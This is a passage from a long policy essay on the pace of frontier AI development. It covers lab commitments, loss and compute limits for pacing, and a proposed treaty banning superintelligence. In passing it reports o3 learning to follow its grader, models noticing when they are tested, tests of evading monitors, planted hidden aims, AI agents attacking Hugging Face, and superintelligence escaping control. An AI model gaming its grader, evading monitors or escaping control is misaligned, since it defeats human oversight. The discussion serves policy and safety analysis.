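A rough calculation can compare the harm of delay with the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people. A one-year delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation counts only people alive today and treats the benefits as certain once AI arrives. Both assumptions favour haste. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent,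 and thinks a year of work could lower it to 9 per cent, should accept the delay. Amodei's support for a slower pace suggests he makes a similar judgement.

The third argument is that if careful companies in democracies did not build AI, authoritarian states would. Amodei wrote in September that holding back "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and in November that such states must not build it first. A government that had the most capable AI to itself could use it for surveillance and war, and its rivals might never catch up.

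How much this supports continuing depends on the size of the lead and on what else could protect it. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei himself thinks democracies have enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that they have other ways to slow China down, such as limits on chip exports. American advances may also help Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the outputs of better American ones, a technique called distillation.

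The argument also depends on the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, it would matter little whether they worked in a democracy. The fear of authoritarian AI is therefore no reason to build systems that people can't control, though it is a strong reason to stay ahead with systems that they can.

### Safety work and the next launch

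Critics say safety work inside a company helps it release its next model. Anthropic's own account partly supports this. One purpose of the Responsible Scaling Policy was to make staff treat important safeguards as requirements for launching a model. Once the safeguards were ready, nothing in the policy prevented the launch.

The reply is that the model is then released with safeguards it would otherwise lack. This is convincing for misuse, because a classifier that blocks instructions for making a pathogen reduces a specific harm. And if other companies are about to release equally capable models, holding this one back would not stop the capability from becoming available.

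The reply is less convincing for models with aims of their own. Training a model not to misbehave in tests may leave the cause in place, as the o3 experiments suggest, and it removes the warning that might have made the company wait. Such safety work could increase the danger. Work that shows where a problem comes from, or gives a company grounds to delay a launch, does not have this effect.

When a developer moves researchers from building models to safety work, it also slows development directly, because fewer researchers are left to make the next model more capable. In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring. Nolan reported that the company is now moving more than 100 others.

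### The belief that one must lead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning, and later led a team that built research tools. Zarkesh resigned around the end of August 2026, partly because of doubts that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, explains how good intentions could lead a company to make the race worse.

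If staff believe their company will do more good than its competitors, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and any safety measure that might let a competitor overtake it starts to look harmful. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance. Eventually, Zarkesh writes, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

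The belief also affects how the company sees its rivals. Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier partly by its distrust of other developers. If it trusted them more, its own speed would be harder to justify, so it has a lasting reason to think badly of them. Zarkesh thinks this has already hindered cooperation among American companies and with China.

A recent test of this is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' pretraining losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies usually keep these figures secret because they show how fast their models are improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate, and worries that Anthropic will find it hard to respond in kind. But Zarkesh also concedes in the letter that OpenAI may favour limits based on this measure because such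 limits would suit its position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do.

Thompson (2026) made a related criticism from a business point of view in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in June, arguing that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

Amodei writes that the purpose of the race to the top is to set an example that market pressure will lead rivals to copy, and denies that it is an attempt to finish before less careful developers do. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zarkesh accepts much of this and credits the company for its published research, its work on regulation, the outside evaluators and the delay to the next model, but disagrees about the net effect. Zarkesh saw the company's decisions from inside, so the letter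 is good evidence about how people there reason. It is weaker evidence about how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed, which no employee could observe.

Anthropic has sometimes given its critics evidence for their case. After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin included in his list. The comment contradicts Amodei's footnote, and Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

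In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argues that anyone who takes responsibility for building a dangerous technology because they can do it more safely than the competition has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a company that builds powerful AI because it cannot stop the race should be working very hard to make stopping possible. Soares does not claim to know whether being safer than the competition makes it moral to build such a technology.

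### How Anthropic's commitments changed

The race to the top depends on companies keeping the promises that others copy. In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were in place. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

The old promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to any case where another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the whole commitment was therefore conditional, though many people thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct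 them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It had also planned to commit to protection strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but it now recommends this for the industry instead. Its stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

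Here the company applies the harm-reduction argument to its own rules, which shows a weakness in the argument. It implies that a careful developer should keep a safeguard only if it can do so and stay in the race. As competition gets fiercer, the developer can keep fewer safeguards.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone and publish more about the dangers, which it did through regular risk reports and a list of public safety goals. They think an honest weak commitment is better than a strong one that nobody will keep. Their main worry is that other companies, having imitated the safeguards,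 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay in November, and Anthropic no longer had a rule that required it. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, at least for six weeks. But Anthropic has lost a commitment that outsiders could hold it to when slowing down becomes expensive.

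### The condition for stopping

In his November essay, Amodei made the whole case for continuing conditional on his belief that AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Without that condition, the harm-reduction argument would justify continuing however bad the evidence became.

As he words it, however, the condition is very hard to meet, because it depends on whether safe AI is possible, and no experiment could show that it isn't. Even if every known method failed, a hopeful developer could still believe that someone would find a new one. The present evidence that known methods are not enough for much more capable systems therefore does not meet the condition. Under a stricter condition, Anthropic would stop unless it had a method it had good reason to trust.

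The current Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to this, but only in certain circumstances. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress because AI is doing the research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety measures if they are all strong, but only to "strongly consider" a pause if a careless competitor is close behind.

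The commitment is thus weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. If so, a delay under this rule would be very short.

Anthropic has not said in advance what evidence would make it conclude that AI cannot be built safely. In its policy, it says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or what safeguards will be enough. It tried to be more definite in the 2023 version, but says it ran into trouble. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Other companies' frameworks also generally match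 safeguards to capabilities. Companies can use such frameworks to decide when to add protection, but not when to give up on an approach.

Ambiguous tests are a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that it waits when a result is unclear. A company can still commit in advance to stop training more capable models if it sees certain evidence, for instance if fixes for known alignment failures kept breaking down under further reinforcement learning, or if its auditors repeatedly failed to find hidden aims that colleagues had planted in test models. Either result would show that the company could not yet build or recognise safe AI, but would leave open whether safe AI is possible in principle.

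Anthropic will soon face a small version of this decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will judge its own progress while its competitors continue training. The policy acknowledges that third parties would be better judges of whether a developer's safety case is good enough, and that they should judge all frontier developers at once.

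## The case for slowing down together

If Anthropic delays its next model while its rivals keep training theirs, the delay can achieve only so much. Suppose Anthropic would build a dangerous system in 12 months and a rival would build one in 13. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, the first dangerous system arrives just one month later, and the rival builds it. If both wait six weeks, it arrives the full six weeks later and the companies stay in the same order.

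Supporters of pacing want the companies to wait together and use the time to make the current architecture safer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening a curve. Companies or governments would choose a speed and adjust it as conditions change. Leicht also distinguishes pacing from ordinary safety law. A government could slow development without telling companies how to make a model safe, just to give lawmakers and the people who defend computer networks time to react before the next model arrives.

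### The July 2026 statement

The idea got its name from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier companies published in July. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions that people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. A copy from that month lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI.

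They reasoned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might then need more time to catch up. But competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier AI development.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. People who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary could therefore sign the same statement. It left hard questions open, such as who would set the speed and what would count as too fast. Some signatories wanted more, and said so in comments beside it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote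 that companies had to coordinate to slow the race because none would stop alone.

### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei's September essay turned the request into a plan. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

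1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

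Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators at once. The other steps need people whom Anthropic does not control, and in November Amodei set out five principles for a law that would bind every company at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describe them in detail:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
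- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company waits before it uses a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
- Once a model reaches certain levels of capability, its developer may not train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

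Amodei proposes the waiting period to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. The wait would put a gap of perhaps 60 to 90 days between generations, which an agency could extend. He regards recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree and does not object to lesser forms, such as using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years.

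Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum. According to Mowshowitz, he would let states go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law.

The last principle depends on whether someone can tell when safety has caught up with capability. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects the judgement calls to be contested because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Pachocki tries to avoid part of this difficulty by proposing a limit tied to a number.

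### What pretraining loss measures

Developers can test a pretrained model on text that it has never seen by checking what probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

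In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) disclosed the prediction losses of OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. A falling loss can therefore show that models are becoming more capable before anyone knows what the new capabilities will be.

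According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to detect more often when they are being tested, and today's main methods of auditing alignment to work less well on them.

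He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers would then set the next limit and the next milestone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and said he hoped the field would agree to common limits.

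### How fast the loss is falling

OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

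Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which would leave developers very little time to agree on a limit and a milestone.

The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep fall comes from catching up. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. He also notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text, but he doubts that explanation. Results from other companies would help settle this, and Anthropic has published its own curve.

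### Objections to a loss limit

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released that curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks.

One problem with a common limit on loss is that companies measure loss on different text and in different units. David Manheim explains the problem of units in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Only the second model would break a rule that loss per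 token must stay above 0.80.

This is fairly easy to fix. Developers could divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and an outside body could test every model on the same text. OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that the adjustment was not hard.

Kaplan's other objection is much more damaging. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which can make it far more capable while leaving the loss almost unchanged. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

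| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability, but not an upper bound.

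A limit on pretraining alone would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and the experiments in which o3 learned to follow its grader make this a serious worry. The limit could therefore slow AI development but make AI systems more dangerous for their level of ability.

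Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so his proposal is closer to Kaplan's than it first appears. Kaplan would combine a capability score measured after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Gaming the limit

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has raised further problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a company that trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. The model would therefore satisfy any perplexity limit while remaining extremely useful.

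Anyone would notice that trick, but a company could find subtler ones, or change its training method for honest reasons in a way that raises the loss. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check whether it can predict better than its measured loss suggests. Manheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other measures, unless someone deliberately sabotages it.

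Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while the limit holds, researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies could not yet use in full. If someone stole those methods, or one company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. This resembles an objection to the 2023 pause, that better chips would pile up while training stopped, but training methods are easier to steal than chips.

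They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because even a temporary delay gains time and because companies could improve a rough standard once they had one. But they think it's plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through reinforcement learning alone. If so, a lasting slowdown would have to limit something else.

### Limiting computing power

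Larsen and other members of the group would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company first log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals once an independent auditor has checked them. In their illustration, the limit cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power. Most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, and some to safety research and safeguards.

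This limit has an advantage over a loss limit because it covers reinforcement learning and the experiments researchers use to discover new methods. It also differs from a cap on the size of a single training run, which may no longer restrain much. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better methods had contributed more to the models' progress than larger training runs had.

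Separating capabilities research from safety work is difficult. Larsen and Dean would count work as capabilities research if it advances capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Without this rule, companies could relabel capabilities research as safety work, but the rule would also restrict some useful safety work. Leicht thinks limits on resources are easy to agree to and fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before going further and limits on how much progress it may make at a time.

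### What Anthropic has done, and how much time it gains

Anthropic has begun to try some of this itself. It is delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it in the meantime. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers against misuse, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, but says the wait could grow longer.

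The AI Futures Project has used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time several measures would gain. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research becomes automated | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
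| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| Cap of 15 per cent on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | about a year until AI progress speeds up explosively |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, which gives the later run a better starting point. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, but even an effect several times larger would be only a week or two. A wait gains more because it is repeated with each new model.

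Anthropic's steps still have some value despite these numbers. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay shows that a company will accept a real competitive disadvantage. The 14-day wait also lets Anthropic practise following a rule that a government might later impose for longer. But if safety research needs another year, voluntary steps of this size are unlikely to provide it.

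### Competition law and outside checks

To slow down by more than that, the companies would probably need an agreement, which may be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such deals usually hurt customers. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train better models until some later date would look much like such a deal, even if the motive were safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

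How companies adopt a limit could therefore matter as much as the limit itself. Pachocki wrote of developers jointly setting norms, while Kaplan describes the same proposal as one that labs could adopt individually, each committing to a common limit. Separate commitments are legally safer, though a court might still suspect a hidden agreement. Any company could also withdraw its commitment. A law setting the limit would remove most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of bargaining with each other.

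In a joint slowdown, each company has to believe that the others are complying. A rival cannot measure the loss of a model it has never seen, or tell from outside whether a company is using its newest model for research. Evaluators embedded in the company could check both. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published three things for them to monitor: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

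Leicht warns that if AI systems rapidly build their own successors, even embedded experts will find it hard to tell whether development is safe. A waiting period is easier to check than a safety standard, because evaluators would only have to find out when a model finished training and what the company used it for afterward.

### The United States and China

The Trump administration has sent mixed signals. Parekh writes that it called the idea a hoax after Amodei's September essay, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed it. But the White House has since taken several steps in the direction Amodei wanted. Altman says that under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, labs agreed to set safety standards and best practices, and Amodei says the accord also included support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. These measures would help enforce a speed limit but do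 not set one.

The White House also moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this, though he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. A hotline can help the two governments respond to an accident, but it does not show how fast each country is advancing, which both would need to know before they could slow down together.

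How long the United States could slow down without China depends on its lead, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If American companies stopped advancing and Chinese ones kept their normal pace, a nine-month lead would last nine months. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models and may steal American methods. If their pace fell by half, the same lead would last eighteen months. Nobody knows how much they would slow down, but on this reasoning the United States could start alone and still gain useful time.

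### Too weak, or unworkable

Lifland thinks this would not be nearly enough. He believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing. Manheim would also begin by stopping all training until there are agreed rules. Both think that pacing, as Amodei describes it, gets the burden of proof backwards, because development continues while people work out what would make it safe.

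Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His disagreement with Lifland is largely about how long safety research will take. A modest domestic slowdown can be enough for someone who expects good safety methods within a year or two, but not for someone who expects them to take ten years.

Other critics distrust the companies' motives. When Amodei argued for AI rules in the past, people accused him of hype and of trying to capture regulators, and leading companies do stand to gain from rules that preserve the current order. Each company may also prefer a measure that suits its own position, as Zarkesh concedes OpenAI may have done. There is some evidence that the companies aren't purely self-interested. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures that help their competitors, and Anthropic's proposed law would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. An independent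 body should still choose the measure and the limit, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post does not name one.

Leicht complains that many people now say they support pacing, but few can defend a particular way of doing it. He expects American politicians to try pacing anyway once fast progress or further incidents alarm them enough, and he no longer thinks fear of China will hold them back. He predicts that if nobody has a workable mechanism ready by then, they will use blunt ones, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning the deployment of new models. He therefore thinks that even people who want AI to advance quickly have reason to help design a pacing mechanism now.

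## The case for a ban on building superintelligence

Pacing lets development continue while researchers look for ways to make it safe. People who want a ban think nobody should build superintelligence until those ways exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty to establish such a ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) opens with the reason, which is that if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

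If the method itself fails, applying it carefully helps very little, because any company that uses it still ends up with systems whose aims nobody can check.

The strength of the case for a ban depends on the size of the risk. Suppose developing the current architecture would lead to catastrophe 90 per cent of the time if the developers were careful and 95 per cent if they were careless. Suppose also that a failed attempt at a ban would leave development to the careless developers. The attempt would still be worth making if it had more than about a 5 per cent chance of success. If the two risks were 5 and 25 per cent, it would need more than an 80 per cent chance.

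Supporters want the ban to bind everyone worldwide, so that no company would lose its place by obeying. Otherwise, even a company that fears the technology has a reason to continue while its rivals do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call this a collective action problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's full draft. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but other countries did not, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

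Scher and colleagues think someone can support a ban without being as pessimistic as MIRI. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

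More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the open letter at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total has since passed 71,000. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Steve Bannon, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The AI Safety Newsletter calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

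Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement sets no end date, but it covers only superintelligence, which its introduction describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. It leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree, and how a government would know that a company was close to building superintelligence. People with very different politics could sign it partly because it is so short.

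### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Unlike the Statement, it has no condition for lifting the ban, which would be permanent, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

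Its definition of superintelligence is much wider than the Statement's, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some of today's models already qualify. The problem with a narrower definition is that nobody can test whether a system meets it until someone has built the system, which may be too late.

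### What MIRI's treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training. They would therefore limit the number of calculations a developer may use in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
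| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

These limits are strict enough that the treaty would have forbidden the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and because better methods will get more out of the same computing power.

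Governments would track AI chips to enforce the limits. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a forbidden training run. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

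Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun some of the reported computing jobs to check the reports. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring devices inside the chips could eventually replace much of this work, but good ones may take two to five years to develop.

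The United States and China would initially run the treaty together, and each could veto decisions. If someone reported a secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, but China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one at home. Each would also use its own intelligence services to look for cheating, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Because of the vetoes, the treaty would depend largely on spying and whistleblowers in the two countries that matter most.

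### Countries that do not join

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty, so joining would be the easiest way for most countries to get chips. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters first.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, treaty members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would allow them to sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips and launch military strikes on data centres, whether or not the country was a member. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would not have made that promise. If it had nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues think stating the threat openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry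 it out.

### The limits on research

A limit on computing power alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over four years, which would put it under the treaty's limit. Savings can also come suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years' worth at once.

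The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Officials would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research, but work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

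Restricting research is the most contested part of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it "normally a bad idea". Inspectors can count chips, but a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing. The treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to do restricted work and check where they work now. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and any of them might have the next important idea.

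A ban on publishing also conflicts with free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could rule.

Officials would also find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research. Training from human feedback, for example, served both purposes, so they might have banned it. The treaty also lets officials restrict other approaches, including brain-inspired AI, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. A researcher who switched architectures to avoid the dangers of the current one could find the new work banned too.

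### Enforcement compared with drugs

A ban on building superintelligence would probably be easier to enforce than drug prohibition, which gives people good reason to doubt that bans work. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. By contrast, farmers can grow opium poppies in many countries, a small laboratory can turn the opium into heroin, and one courier can carry a valuable amount in a bag.

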